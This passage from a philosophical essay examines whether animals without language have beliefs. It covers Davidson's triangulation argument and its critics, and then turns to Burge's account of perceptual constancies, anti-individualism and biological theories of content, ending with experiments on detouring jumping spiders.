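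A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Weiss shows how much Davidson's argument depends on surprise. Arthur, a kind of superdog from another planet, hatches alone on earth and has no language and no contact with other creatures, though people observe him through one-way mirrors. He finds a shiny metal, heats it and tries to hammer it flat, but fails. He tries again more methodically and fails again. He paces, sits down and stares ahead for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, heats the metal again and hammers it flat. Weiss takes this as strong evidence that Arthur has reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson complains that Weiss's description begs the question, but agrees that if Arthur is surprised, he has beliefs, including beliefs about his beliefs. Davidson must therefore deny that Arthur is surprised, and his only ground is that Arthur has no language.

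*Thought and Talk* argues for the fourth claim in a different way, by considering how we interpret speech. Whether a speaker accepts a sentence as true depends on both what she takes it to mean and what she believes, but a listener who knows neither can observe only whether she accepts it. Davidson says that the listener makes progress by assuming that most of her beliefs are correct. When she accepts a false sentence, he attributes the mismatch to error, which requires the idea of a belief that can be true or false. Davidson infers that we understand belief only through this role in interpreting speech, so only a creature that interprets speech can have the concept. This explains well why interpreters need the concept, but it does not rule out other uses for it. For example, an animal competing for food might benefit greatly from knowing that its rival is wrong about where the food is.

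In *Rational Animals*, Davidson thought it clear that conversation is enough for grasping the contrast between belief and truth, because two people who disagree must take themselves to be talking about the same world. He also needed to show that nothing else is enough. "I confess I do not know how to show this", he wrote, adding that he had no idea how else a creature could arrive at the concept of objective truth. He offered an analogy from surveying instead of an argument.

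### Triangulation

A person bolted to the ground could tell the direction of a distant object but often not its distance. Someone who can walk a few paces and look again can work out the distance from the two lines of sight. Davidson suggests that two creatures get a sense of an objective world in a similar way, with language as the base line between them.

"The Second Person" uses the analogy to explain what thoughts are about. Davidson begins with a dog that hears a bell, gets food and later salivates at the sound. He asks why we say that the dog responds to the bell, since it would respond in the same way if something else made the air near its ears vibrate as the bell does, or if the right nerve endings fired. There is more reason to call the firing of the nerve endings the stimulus, because a ringing bell produces the response only if nothing interferes on the way. The same question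 arises about a child who learns to say "table" when a table is present.

Davidson says we pick out the bell or the table as the cause of a response because of how we ourselves group things. The child finds tables similar, we find tables similar, and we find the child's utterances of "table" similar. One line runs from the child towards the table, another from us towards the table, and a third between us and the child. The first two lines cross at the table, which makes the table the cause that matters. With a single creature, no lines cross. In that case, he thinks, there is no fact about what the creature is responding to, rather than a fact that we have difficulty finding out.

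This much requires no language, and Davidson does not claim that it gives the dog or the child any concepts. The two creatures must also react to each other's reactions, as the child does when a teacher rewards it for saying "table" at the right moment. To have the concept of a table, each must also know that the other has the same object in mind, and Davidson holds that they can know this only by speaking and being understood. They need not speak the same language; one could speak Sherpa and the other English. But on his view, a Robinson Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone would not be able to speak or think.

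Roskies raises two objections to Davidson's triangulation argument. First, joint action or gesture seems able to draw two creatures' attention to one object, just as speech can. Second, a creature can use another as the second point of the triangle only if it already takes the other to be part of the external world, so triangulation presupposes the sense of objectivity it is supposed to explain. Ludwig, in *Triangulation Triangulated*, says that triangulation gives "minimal help" with the problem Davidson meant it to solve.

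The first fault seems more serious. Two dogs that chase a cat and watch each other do so already have the early stages of triangulation. If they still lack beliefs, that can only be because of the last stage, where Davidson brings in speech. But he admitted he could not prove that only speech will do at that stage, so his account of triangulation illustrates his fourth claim without giving a reason to accept it.

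### What "the concept of belief" means

Roskies attacks the main argument by asking what a creature must be able to do to have the concept of belief. She distinguishes demanding, intermediate and weak senses of having that concept, and argues that in each sense the evidence goes against at least one of Davidson's claims.

In the demanding sense, having the concept of belief requires understanding that others can have false beliefs. Psychologists usually test children for this with a story in which a character puts an object somewhere and leaves, and someone else moves it. The child is then asked where the character will look on returning. Children younger than about four tend to point to where the object actually is. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and hardly anyone doubts that they believe and want things. If they lack the concept until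 they are four, belief does not require it, so the second claim is false.

Some psychologists think the story test underestimates young children because it requires too much language and self-control. Onishi and Baillargeon (2005), whose work Roskies cites, instead measured how long infants looked at a scene, since infants tend to look longer at what they do not expect. Their fifteen-month-olds seemed to expect an actor to search where she wrongly believed a toy to be. If that is right, children have the concept before they can say much, and the fourth claim is false. One of Davidson's premises therefore fails whichever test is accepted.

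Davidson could reply to the evidence about both two-year-olds and infants. *Rational Animals* allows for borderline cases, so he could say that two-year-olds are beginning to have beliefs. But if belief can develop by degrees, it might have partly developed in animals too. His reply about infants is stronger. He requires a believer to interpret speech, and *Thought and Talk* leaves open whether an interpreter must also speak. Many fifteen-month-olds understand some words, so they don't clearly lack language in the sense relevant to his argument. Roskies, writing in 2015, notes that later findings could overturn the infant results, and that unpublished work by the psychologist Susan Carey already cast doubt on how to interpret some of the evidence. However, Roskies's argument requires only that one of the two tests be right.

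In the weak sense, a creature has the concept of belief if it grasps that the world can differ from how it takes the world to be. Roskies thinks Davidson has this sense in mind when he writes about surprise, and she cites experiments with much younger infants. Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a toy and put it behind a screen, then did the same with a second toy. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Studies of non-human primates using the same method have had similar results. Roskies concludes that creatures without language can be surprised, and that they notice when the world differs from how they took it to be. She suggests that a mental image would be enough for this. The infant could imagine two toys, compare the image with the scene and trust the scene.

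These experiments don't show as much as she thinks. Davidson distinguished surprise from merely losing a belief, since surprise in his sense includes judging that one had been wrong. Long looking shows that the infant registered a mismatch, and perhaps that it revised its expectation, but not that it thought anything about its earlier state. Experiments in which chimpanzees revise a choice after new evidence are more relevant. But if Davidson insists on the richer kind of surprise, he needs a reason to think that every believer is capable of it, and his example of the coin in the pocket doesn't provide one.

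The intermediate sense requires a creature to attribute mental states to itself or others, but not to understand false belief. Hare and colleagues (2000) found that subordinate chimpanzees (Roskies mistakenly calls them rhesus monkeys) approach food in front of a dominant male only when he cannot see it. By 2015 there was also evidence that monkeys and chimpanzees can tell whether others know something, but not that they recognise when others are mistaken. Roskies admits that her case is weakest here. If having the concept of belief means thinking of others' states as beliefs that help explain their behaviour, she finds no compelling evidence that any animal has it, and she grants that it might require language. She replies that Davidson has given no reason to think that believers must have the concept in this sense.

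An animal that can tell knowledge from ignorance still doesn't meet Davidson's standard, which is telling true belief from false belief. The ape evidence available to Roskies is therefore compatible with his fourth claim, though the toddlers remain a problem for his second. Roskies thinks the argument still sounds convincing because readers take "the concept of belief" weakly when they hear that every believer has it, and strongly when they hear that it takes language. Both claims then seem true, but they are about different concepts, so they no longer support the conclusion.

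### Burge's objection and Davidson's best reply

Burge rejects the second claim regardless of the evidence about infants. His general complaint about intellectual preconditions applies to it, because a creature can meet a condition for having beliefs without representing that condition. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that he makes a similar point about perceptual systems, which operate according to certain principles but no more represent them than the solar system represents Kepler's laws. Davidson is right that a belief must be capable of being false, but the dog at the foot of the oak can meet that condition by being wrong about where the cat is, without needing a thought about being wrong.

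Davidson's best reply is that without such a thought there is no difference between a mistaken belief and a misfiring habit. *Can There Be Thought Without Words?* (Couto 2022) develops this side of his view. Snails and even plants can respond differently to different things when it does them no good, and nobody says that they believe something false. Training does not change this. Young vervet monkeys often give the wrong alarm call, and adults appear to correct them until they improve. In a later essay Davidson compares toilet training a child or a dog with fixing a bathtub so that it will not overflow. The trained child or dog, like the bathtub, then works better but has not learned that what it did before was incorrect. On this view, a creature acts on a belief only if it can recognise reasons and mistakes as such.

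The reply is right that anyone who attributes beliefs to dogs must explain how a belief differs from a disposition to bark at trees, but Davidson's explanation is not the only possible one. A belief can combine with different desires to produce different actions, and with other beliefs to produce new beliefs, while a simple habit ties one response to one stimulus. If the dog ran to the oak when it wanted the cat, kept away from it when it feared the cat, and went to the maple as soon as it saw a tail there, we would have grounds for attributing beliefs to it that do not depend on how it views its own errors. Experiments would have to determine whether any animal's states work like this. Davidson's argument requires that no creature without language could have such states, and his remarks about training do not show that.

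In his review of *Origins of Objectivity* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Endre Begby agrees with most of Burge's criticism but thinks Burge misreads triangulation. Burge takes Davidson to hold that a representation can have a specific content only through a conversation between a speaker and an interpreter. Begby objects that on this interpretation, creatures could have a fully working language before they perceived anything. He notes that Davidson describes triangulation as a "prelinguistic, precognitive situation" that both thought and language need. On Begby's reading of Davidson, all content, perceptual as well as linguistic, rests on shared causal reactions to the world.

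Begby is right about the foundation. But Burge also says that Davidson makes being interpreted by another person a condition of having the concept of objectivity, and this is close to what Davidson wrote in "The Second Person", where each party must speak and be understood. So the correction shows that Davidson didn't hold an absurd view of the order in which things happen, but on his account animals still lack beliefs. Begby accepts that Davidson and Burge still disagree about whether perception can come before language. Burge has another answer to the puzzle about the bell. In discussing Quine, he argues that biology can favour one cause over the others, since animals' needs concern things in their surroundings and not patterns at their nerve endings. If this works for the dog and its bell, a second creature isn't needed to pick out the cause.

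Couto defends Davidson differently, by arguing that he never denied thought to creatures without language. On her reading, he was a sceptic who held that it is useful to say the dog believes its owner is home, but that without speech we could never confirm that it does. This reading would make Davidson's position easier to accept, and it fits his admission that the argument has a gap. But it conflicts with his stated thesis that "a creature cannot have a thought unless it has language", and with his claim that we can go on explaining the behaviour of speechless creatures by attributing beliefs to them while recognising that they have none.

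One of Couto's main quotations also belongs to a different discussion. She cites Davidson's remark that what he has outlined is "not an argument, but a proposal", and one that we need not accept. In *Thought and Talk*, this remark is about a shortcut he had just considered and rejected. According to the shortcut, to say that Jones believes that snow is white is to say that Jones would sincerely utter some sentence with that meaning, which would immediately limit belief to speakers. Davidson objects that a creature without language might be in the same state as Jones, then turns to the argument from interpretation, which he does endorse. The passage shows that he was fair to the other side, but it does not make him a sceptic.

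### Dummett's proto-thoughts

One can reject Davidson's argument and still suspect that the dog's state of mind differs in kind from that of the people at the window. Michael Dummett gave this suspicion a definite form in *Origins of Analytical Philosophy* (1993). In his example, a person driving a car or paddling a canoe judges the speed and course of what is approaching and considers how to avoid it, usually without words. This takes concentration, and the person can get it wrong. Dummett suggests that the person imagines movements within the scene in view. He calls such states proto-thoughts and thinks they lack the structure of thoughts that sentences express.

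A proto-thought is always tied to what its owner is currently doing and perceiving. A woman paddling a canoe may suddenly remember that she left a document at home, which has nothing to do with the river. According to Dummett, animals and infants never have thoughts that are detached from their current activity and perception in this way. Couto lists him with Davidson among those who hold that thought depends on language. This is correct for full thoughts, but Dummett credits the dog with much more than Davidson does, because he allows that it can be mistaken about the cat without having the concept of a mistake.

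The account suits Malcolm's dog well, because the chase is still on, the oak is in front of the dog, and the cat was in view a moment ago. It also explains why it seems odd to ask whether the dog thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight. Anyone who asks this assumes that the dog has a concept of a tree that it could use in other thoughts on other occasions, much as Evans required in his generality constraint. If the dog has only a proto-thought, it may have no such concept.

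Dummett's distinction is easier to test than Davidson's because it concerns what an animal can do with information about things it cannot currently perceive. The case of the apes and the cups does not settle the matter, because although the food is out of sight, the cups are in front of the ape and it is trying to get the food. "Present activity" is also vague. A dog waiting at the door for an owner who left an hour ago is occupied with someone it cannot see, hear or perhaps even smell. Dummett could say that waiting is the activity and that the dog's expectation is part of it. But if he can say that about any behaviour that extends over time, it is hard to imagine what an animal would have to do to show that it had more than proto-thoughts.

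## Burge's account of objective representation in perception

Davidson and Dummett disagree about what the dog at the foot of the oak can think, but Burge begins with what it can see. If the dog sees something tall and solid a few metres away, it already represents a thing in the garden and not just its own sensations, whatever it can or can't think about trees. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Burge argues that this requires neither concepts nor language. In *Perception: First Form of Mind* (2022), he works out the structure of what perceptions represent and gives a formal semantics for it. Both books draw heavily on the science of vision, where Burge finds his starting problem.

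### One pattern of light, many possible causes

The light that reaches an eye does not determine what it came from. A disc 10 cm wide, seen from one metre away, fills an angle of about 5.7 degrees, and so does a disc 20 cm wide seen from two metres. If *s* is the width of the disc, *d* its distance and θ the angle, then tan(θ/2) = *s*/(2*d*), which is 0.05 in both cases. Because this is one equation with two unknowns, even a precise measurement of the angle does not determine the disc's size.

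Shades of grey raise the same difficulty. The light a surface sends to the eye is the light falling on it multiplied by the share it reflects. Black paper that reflects 5% of 1,800 units therefore sends 90 units, the same as white paper that reflects 90% of 100 units. An eye that measured only the light from the paper could not tell black paper in sunshine from white paper in shadow. Ganson, Bronner and Kerr, in *Burge's Defense of Perceptual Content*, cite Hans Wallach's 1948 finding that, with suitable surroundings, the same amount of light can look like any shade from white to black.

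Burge calls this the underdetermination problem. People and many other animals still see sizes and shades correctly most of the time, so something must supply the information missing from the light. The tradition in vision science that runs from Hermann von Helmholtz in the nineteenth century to David Marr in the 1980s explains perception by unconscious and largely automatic processes. Adams and Maher point out in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception* that vision science has mostly rejected, for a century and a half, the idea that perceivers reason from general knowledge about how things look from different places.

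### From registration to a percept

The process begins with sensory registration. Burge's *Reply to Block* (2014) places the earliest visual states at this level. In the paper example, one part of the retina registers 90 units of light and other parts register other amounts.

A series of transformations follows, and Burge calls the laws that describe them formation principles. For shades of grey, one candidate comes from the anchoring theory that Alan Gilchrist and colleagues published in 1999. According to this theory, the surface that sends the most light counts as white, and the other surfaces get their shades from how they compare with it. Suppose a white card lies beside the black paper in the bright light. The card sends 90% of 1,800 units, or 1,620. The paper sends 90, an eighteenth of that, and an eighteenth of the card's 90% is 5%, so the paper comes out black. In the dim light,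 nothing in view sends more than the white paper's 90 units, so that paper comes out white. The same 90 units lead to two different percepts, and both are right. (If both papers lie in one scene, the visual system also has to treat the sunny and shaded regions separately.)

The rule can also lead to mistakes. If a hidden lamp lights only the black paper in an otherwise dark room, its 90 units are the most light in view, so it looks white. The psychologist Adhémar Gelb demonstrated an illusion of this kind in 1929. Psychologists still disagree about whether the anchoring theory is right, but any good theory of lightness has to explain why we usually see shades correctly and why we see Gelb's paper wrongly.

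The visual system needs the disc's distance to determine its size. For nearby objects, one source of distance information is the angle at which the two eyes turn inwards to look at the same point, and the equation then gives the size. Eyes 6.4 cm apart turn inwards by about 3.7 degrees for an object one metre away and about 1.8 degrees for one two metres away. According to Ganson and colleagues, the angle stops being useful at about six metres. This is because it changes very little at that range, by less than a tenth of a degree between six and seven metres. For more distant objects, the visual system must rely on other cues.

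Formation principles work because they suit the surroundings animals live in. Adams and Maher give the example of a table that seems to change shape as someone walks around it. A table that really was changing shape could produce the same images, but such tables are rare, so a visual system that never allows for them will seldom go wrong. Burge compares the principles to filters that remove unlikely causes. Adams and Maher warn against taking this literally, because an air filter receives the particles it blocks, whereas the visual system never receives a list of possible causes.

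A dog can see without knowing any of these principles, and Burge's comparison with Kepler's laws implies that he thinks even its visual system doesn't represent them. Ganson and colleagues note that it remains an open question whether the visual system uses such rules explicitly or merely acts in accordance with them. Burge's case against intellectual requirements on perception doesn't depend on the answer, because even if the visual system stored and used a rule, the dog itself would not know the rule, let alone need words for it.

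### The structure of a percept

The resulting percept has a singular element, which picks out a particular thing, and one or more attributives, which characterise it. In *Reply to Block*, Burge says that the combination has the structure "that *F*", as in "that white sheet". This is the structure of a noun phrase, not a sentence.

The two elements can fail separately. When someone sees Gelb's black paper as white, the singular element succeeds because the person is seeing the paper, but the attributive for white is wrong. When someone hallucinates a sheet of paper, the singular element has nothing to pick out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge holds that perceptual reference succeeds only if at least one attributive fits the thing perceived. The person looking at Gelb's paper meets this condition by perceiving its shape and position correctly, even though they get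 the shade wrong.

Burge describes visual perception as a rich array, laid out somewhat like a map, in which many attributives apply to many things at different levels of detail. English phrases convey a percept poorly, because the visual system has no word for white and does not measure in centimetres.

In his *Review of Tyler Burge*, Schwarz complains that Burge stipulates this structure instead of arguing for it. He asks whether seeing a cloudy sky involves one singular element for the whole sky or one for each cloud, and whether the content of a frog's perception changes if an experimenter secretly replaces the fly it is watching with an identical-looking one. Burge has a good answer about the fly. The frog is in the same kind of state before and after the swap, but on each occasion the state picks out the fly that is causing it. Similarly, the phrase "that fly" keeps its meaning when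 different speakers use it to refer to different flies. Burge's account does not determine how many singular elements there are in a view of clouds. That presumably depends on how the visual system divides up the scene, which experiments would have to establish.

Burge allows only a small range of perceptual attributives. He lists shape, spatial relations, colour, motion and texture, and possibly danger, food and members of the animal's own species. He also includes bodies, disagreeing with the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, who argued that apprehending objects begins where perception ends. *Critical notice of Origins of Objectivity* (Coliva, 2012) explains that, for Burge, seeing something as a body requires the ability to separate a three-dimensional figure from its background, to see it as cohesive and bounded, and to track it over time. He thinks representing something more specifically,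 for example as a baseball bat, requires capacities beyond perception. Endre Begby, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, finds this too restrictive, since people seem to acquire new ways of seeing things through learning.

Davidson asks how the dog thinks of the oak. On Burge's account, the dog can perceive the oak as a tall, solid body in a certain place without representing it as an oak, or even as a tree. It therefore needs no background beliefs about trees to perceive this one.

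### Why constancies bring accuracy with them

When someone looks at the 10 cm disc from two metres away and then moves to one metre away, the angle it subtends at the eye doubles from about 2.9 to 5.7 degrees. The retina registers the change, but the disc still looks the same size. This is size constancy, and Burge thinks capacities of this kind separate perceiving from mere registration.

Burge's reason is that scientists must explain the two differently. The retina registered 90 units because 90 units arrived, and adding that the retina was right explains nothing more. But 90 units can lead to a percept of black or of white, so the amount of light alone does not explain the percept. A psychologist also has to say what the percept represents the surface as being, and by what principles the visual system arrived at it. The same principles should predict when the percept will be wrong, so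 accuracy and inaccuracy are part of the explanation.

Begby notes that Burge is certain that constancies are sufficient for perception but only conjectures that they are necessary. Critics attack both claims, but only the sufficiency claim matters for whether animals without language perceive. If it is true, any animal that has constancies perceives. Refuting the necessity claim would mean that even more animals perceive than Burge believes.

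Adams and Maher deny that constancies are enough. They draw on the philosopher John Haugeland, who observed that recognising something can go wrong, whereas a mere response cannot. Size constancy lets an animal respond to the disc and not only to the light at its eye, but this is still a response. If responding to nearby stimulation does not amount to representing it, it is not obvious why responding to something further away should. Burge would say that the two differ in the kind of explanation they require, not in distance. That seems right, but it does not explain where the standard of correctness comes from. To explain that, he needs his account of what fixes the content of a percept.

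Ganson and colleagues argue instead that seeing distance by turning the eyes inwards involves neither a constancy nor an assumption about the world, though they accept that it is perception if anything is. The visual system gets the eyes' positions and works out the distance by geometry, so it has no underdetermination to overcome. Burge calls the ability "distance constancy", because a red circle, a blue square and a moving black body can all look equally far away. His critics reply that psychologists recognise no such constancy, and that if it counts, so should the steadiness of a burning pain while the heat varies slightly.

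They are right that Burge stretches the notion of constancy here, and this casts doubt on his claim that the constancies form a single natural kind. But it is less clear that geometry alone explains how the animal perceives distance. Geometry gives the distance to the point where the two lines of sight cross, while the animal needs the distance to the disc. These are usually the same, but in a stereoscope, which shows each eye its own picture, the lines of sight can cross where there is nothing, and the viewer still sees an object there. The visual system behaves as though there were an object at that point, and it can be wrong about this.

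Schwarz objects that Burge cites much science but ignores Bayesian models of perception, which treat perceiving as estimating the most probable cause. These models, he says, use a notion of content that does not depend on constancies. Coliva similarly observes that scientists often use the word "representation" for states that have no accuracy conditions in Burge's sense, so Burge is reconstructing their practice and not simply reporting it. This weakens his claim to have found the boundary that scientists draw, but not his explanation of how we see discs and sheets of paper. Bayesian models also explain how we see these things without attributing concepts to the perceiver.

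### What fixes the content of a percept

Burge answers the question about correctness with anti-individualism, the view he is best known for. National Tsing Hua University's *Tyler Burge's Main Claims* (2011) quotes his statement that "the natures of many mental states are constitutively dependent on relations to the environment". "Constitutively" means that these relations help make a state what it is, and do not merely cause it.

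He first argued for the view in 1979, using examples that involve language. In one, a man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, not knowing that doctors use the word only for diseases of the joints. A second man, exactly like him and with the same internal history, says the same words in a community where doctors do use "arthritis" for such pains in the thigh. The second man's belief is true, but it is not about arthritis, because nobody around him has that concept. The two men therefore have different thoughts even though nothing inside them differs.

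Burge told Carlos Muñoz-Suárez in *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014) that perception depends on the pattern of causal relations between perceivers and the physical world, either in the individual's own history or in the evolution of its species. It does not depend on how a community uses its words. He gives the example of two people who, like their ancestors, normally went into corresponding states when they met red things. Because those states have been connected with red things, both people see a fire engine as red, even if their brains differ so much that the experience feels different to each of them.

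These causal relations still involve many things, including light and the retina. Burge identifies which of these a percept is about by considering what animals do. Animals ate, mated and moved around long before any of them could perceive, and biologists explain those activities in terms of food, mates and obstacles. So we should expect percepts to be about things of that sort, not about the retina or the stranger candidates philosophers have proposed. Burge uses the same reasoning to answer Davidson's puzzle about the dog and the bell.

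An animal's needs rule out whole categories of things that a perceptual state might represent, but they do not show whether the state represents size or shape. To find that out, psychologists test what the animal can tell apart and what it continues to treat as the same when the stimulation changes. As Coliva explains, Burge requires only that the animal can distinguish a disc from alternatives that matter in its normal surroundings, not from every conceivable imitation.

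An animal's needs also explain why a percept belongs to the whole animal, although its visual system forms the percept. The whole dog eats and runs away, and it does so by seeing food, threats and obstacles. Philosophers such as John McDowell object that the states psychologists describe may only make perception possible, without being the animal's own perceptions. According to Ganson and colleagues, Burge replies that psychologists say they are explaining perception itself, and that they test their theories against what people report seeing. The second point helps only with creatures that can report what they see, so the evidence that a dog itself perceives, and not just its visual system, has to come from its behavior.

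Burge claims that reflection alone can show that every representation needs such a history. Coliva doubts this, and suggests that the standard of accuracy might instead come from discovering how most organisms with similar senses normally represent their surroundings. But nearly everyone misperceives the moon as larger near the horizon than high in the sky, so the normal way of seeing something cannot be what makes it accurate. Burge may still be mistaken about what we can know by reflection. That mistake would not undermine his account of animals, since he could defend anti-individualism as an assumption of successful vision science.

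### Strawson, Evans and Quine

Burge calls the view he opposes Individual Representationalism. It holds that an individual can represent the physical world objectively only if it can also represent some of the conditions that make this possible. Bertrand Russell held an early version, in which people are directly aware only of private sense data and reach physical objects through descriptions built out of logic. Later in the twentieth century, P. F. Strawson, Gareth Evans and W. V. Quine gave up on building the world out of sense data, but they still required the perceiver to represent some of those conditions.

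Strawson held that to recognise a body, a perceiver must be able to represent certain general principles, be disposed to accept them, and grasp the difference between how things seem and how they are. Burge objects that Strawson never considers whether one could single out a thing just by seeing it. A dog that watches a cat run along a fence keeps track of one cat because its visual system treats continuous movement as the movement of a single body. The dog does not need a general principle about bodies to do this. Strawson and Evans also held that objectivity requires representing space. Burge denies this, as does Mandik in *Objectivity Without Space*.

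Evans thought that the senses supply states that carry information about objects, but that these states become perceptual only within a framework of concepts. Burge reads him as relying on two unstated steps, from perception to consciousness and from consciousness to propositional thought, and rejects both. Coliva thinks Burge misreads Evans. She argues that Evans required more than perceptual discrimination for thinking about a particular thing, and assumed that creatures can discriminate things in perception without meeting that requirement.

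Quine held that there is "no entity without identity". On his view, an individual that represents rabbits must be able to represent what makes something the same rabbit or a different one, and this requires the linguistic apparatus for telling objects apart. He also argued that behaviour leaves open what a word refers to, since any behaviour that fits reference to rabbits also fits reference to undetached parts of rabbits. Burge replies that animals' needs already favour whole rabbits. Begby thinks this overlooks how close Quine came to the same idea. Quine wrote of an innate sense of similarity that is "part of our animal birthright", and he thought natural selection had made it follow the divisions in nature. Quine and Burge still disagree about whether sorting things by similarity, without any grasp of identity, is enough for representing objects. Burge thinks it is when perceptual constancies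 are involved.

Burge thinks all three make the same mistake as Davidson in supposing that a creature must represent the conditions it has to meet. Formation principles show how a visual system can meet these conditions without the animal knowing anything about them. The mistake also implies, implausibly, that babies and most animals do not perceive anything, even though their visual systems work much like those of human adults.

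Begby calls this criticism "devastating" while conceding that Burge's readings are often unfair. Strawson, for example, defined a "solipsistic consciousness" as one that has no use for the distinction between itself and other things, but Burge holds him to the ordinary meaning of "solipsist". Burge has refuted the three philosophers if they were explaining perception. If they were instead explaining thought about particular things, or reference in language, his argument from vision science does not apply to their claims, and they may be right that thinking requires much more than seeing. Coliva adds that Burge says too little about how a map-like percept could become part of a thought.

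### Where Burge and Frege conflict

Frege wrote in 1918 that sense impressions alone cannot give us access to the external world and that something non-sensible must be added. Burge agrees that the effects of light on the eye are not enough. His formation principles are also non-sensible, in the sense that nobody perceives them. If Wolfgang Malzkorn is right that Frege's non-sensible element is a faculty that turns impressions into perceptions, the two views may look almost identical.

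But Burge asks how a single animal gets a definite percept from ambiguous light, whereas Frege wanted to know how two people with different private impressions can still see the same tree. Rousse points out that Frege mentions retinal images to show how much people's impressions differ, not to ask how the mind processes those images.

Burge's theory also offers an answer to Frege's question. Suppose one person sees the 10 cm disc from one metre and another sees it from two metres. The disc spans 5.7 degrees of the first person's visual field and 2.9 degrees of the second's, but both see a disc of the same size because of size constancy, the same capacity that lets one person see a constant size while walking. Neither has to judge anything or understand that the other might disagree.

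Frege and Burge disagree about what must be added to sense impressions for someone to see a thing. For Frege it was apparently the power of thinking, whereas Burge says that automatic processes in the senses are enough, and that a creature can perceive a tree without being able to think at all. Frege introduces the non-sensible addition to explain how people see things, and his example is a tree. Burge could accept the requirement if it applied only to seeing *that* something is so, as in Frege's example of the five petals, since Burge also regards such seeing as propositional. But they cannot both be right about seeing things, and vision science supports Burge, because psychologists can explain how people see a thing's size and position without supposing that they think anything about it.

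Frege asked what could lead someone out of a private inner world. Burge holds that there is no such world to escape from, because the first things an animal perceives are things in its environment. The animal does not first become aware of its sensory registration and then interpret it.

### Is accuracy a kind of biological usefulness?

Burge also has critics on the other side, who think he makes representation too special. Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain representation in biological terms, without assuming a distinctively psychological notion of accuracy. Neither thinks representation requires language, so their dispute with Burge is about what accuracy is.

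Their theories grew out of a simpler idea, that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Adams and Maher illustrate the problem with this idea using a fossil dug up in 1676. Its size and shape carry information about the thigh bone of a Megalosaurus. But the fossil cannot misrepresent the bone, because it carries information only about whatever gave it that size and shape. People can misread the fossil, but the error is in their interpretation.

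Biological function seems to allow for error. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood had more offspring, and a heart that does not pump is failing to do what it should. Similarly, a sensory state might have the function of indicating predators. If it occurs when there is no predator, it has failed to perform that function, and on this view misrepresentation consists in this kind of failure.

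Burge accepts that every perceptual state has a biological function, but he finds a "root mismatch" between failing to perform a function and being inaccurate. He told Muñoz-Suárez that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". A prey animal that often runs from harmless shadows may survive longer than one that waits to be sure, and the extra running may make it stronger and more agile. Its false alarms are inaccurate, but they don't reduce its fitness and may increase it. Burge argues that natural selection favours the useful responses that come from detecting predators, not detection for its own sake.

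Millikan had a reply to part of this in "Biosemantics" (1989). Beavers slap the water with their tails to signal danger, and other beavers then take cover. She holds that the slap means danger because taking cover serves its purpose only when there is danger. A slap when there is no danger is therefore false, even if beavers benefit from slapping too often. Slaps have to coincide with danger only often enough for taking cover to have benefited beavers in the past, so on her theory we should expect frequent false alarms.

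The animal that grows stronger by running from shadows is a harder case, because the false alarm itself does some good. Millikan can answer that the exercise would help the animal just as much whatever set off the alarm. The benefit of exercise therefore cannot explain why the alarm should correspond to predators, and it has no bearing on what the alarm means. This answer is reasonable, so Burge's example does not refute her.

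Gelb's black paper gives Burge a better argument. Vision scientists can predict that the paper will look white without knowing whether this mistake has ever harmed an animal. They explain how the percept arises and why it is wrong without mentioning survival. A defender of Millikan could say that the visual system has the function of producing states that match the shades of surfaces, because such states were generally useful, and that any state that fails to match is an error even when it is harmless. But to say which states should match which properties, this defender would have to rely on the results of vision science, and Millikan's theory would then add little to them. Burge makes roughly this complaint in the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, where he calls explanations in terms of function and information too unspecific. He also says there that science is always open to reductions in principle,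 which is more cautious than his claim in *Origins of Objectivity* that biological explanations cannot reduce explanations of accuracy.

Ganson and colleagues defend Dretske in another way, by asking when the content of a state helps to explain what an animal does. Suppose a rat learns that the white-walled corridors in a maze contain food, and starts to follow white walls. It would stop if the food disappeared, so what the sight of white indicates helps to explain its behaviour. Content does not help to explain a fixed instinctive reaction, because the animal would go on reacting in the same way even if the state came to indicate something else. This would be so even if size or lightness constancy produced the state, so Ganson and colleagues conclude that constancies do not guarantee that content explains anything.

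Burge objects to Dretske that representation cannot begin with learning, because a rat must already see the walls as white in order to learn anything about white walls. He could also reply that his critics want to explain why the animal moves, while vision scientists want to explain why a surface looks white to it, and that content may be needed for the second explanation even if it adds nothing to the first. But Burge also says that percepts belong to the whole animal because they guide what it does, which makes this reply harder to defend. If an animal's every reaction were fixed in advance, he would have to show that its behaviour depended on what it perceived and not just on the state of its visual system.

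## Which animals perceive: experiments and borderline cases

Even very small animals can behave flexibly, which matters for Burge because an animal whose reactions were all fixed in advance would be a hard case for him. *Portia*, a genus of tropical jumping spiders about a centimetre long, hunts other spiders and often reaches them by roundabout paths. In the wild, some of these paths are more than a metre long and first lead away from the prey. In the lecture that Barcellos translated, Burge names spiders and bees as simple animals that have perceptual constancies but no propositional beliefs. He denies that the salmon's sense of smell is perceptual, although the fish relies largely on smell for significant stretches of its journey home.

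### Spiders that walk away from their prey

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, put hungry spiders one at a time on a platform 25 cm high. From the top, a spider could see two dishes, each at the end of a bent metal rod that it could climb from the floor. A lure, made of a dead spider glued to cork, hung above one dish, and the experimenters jiggled it until the live spider turned towards it. They had sprayed the lure to remove its smell, and they wiped the apparatus with acetone between trials so that no spider could follow another's trail. Once the spider left the platform, it could not see the lure again until it had gone most of the way along the rod.

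The experimenters used six layouts and put the lure in either dish, making twelve set-ups. In some, the spider had to walk directly away from the lure or past the wrong rod to reach the right one. They tested 624 spiders once each, and none had any experience of detours. Most of the spiders that climbed a rod chose the right one, a statistically significant result in five of the six layouts. In the sixth, too few spiders climbed either rod. Many spiders chose neither rod, and 85% of these wandered about on the floor before leaving.

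Spiders on the wrong rod gave up more often than spiders on the right one, even on stretches where neither group could see the lure. Almost half of those on the wrong rod gave up at the top of its first vertical section. Tarsitano and Jackson do not know how the spiders could tell they were on the wrong rod.

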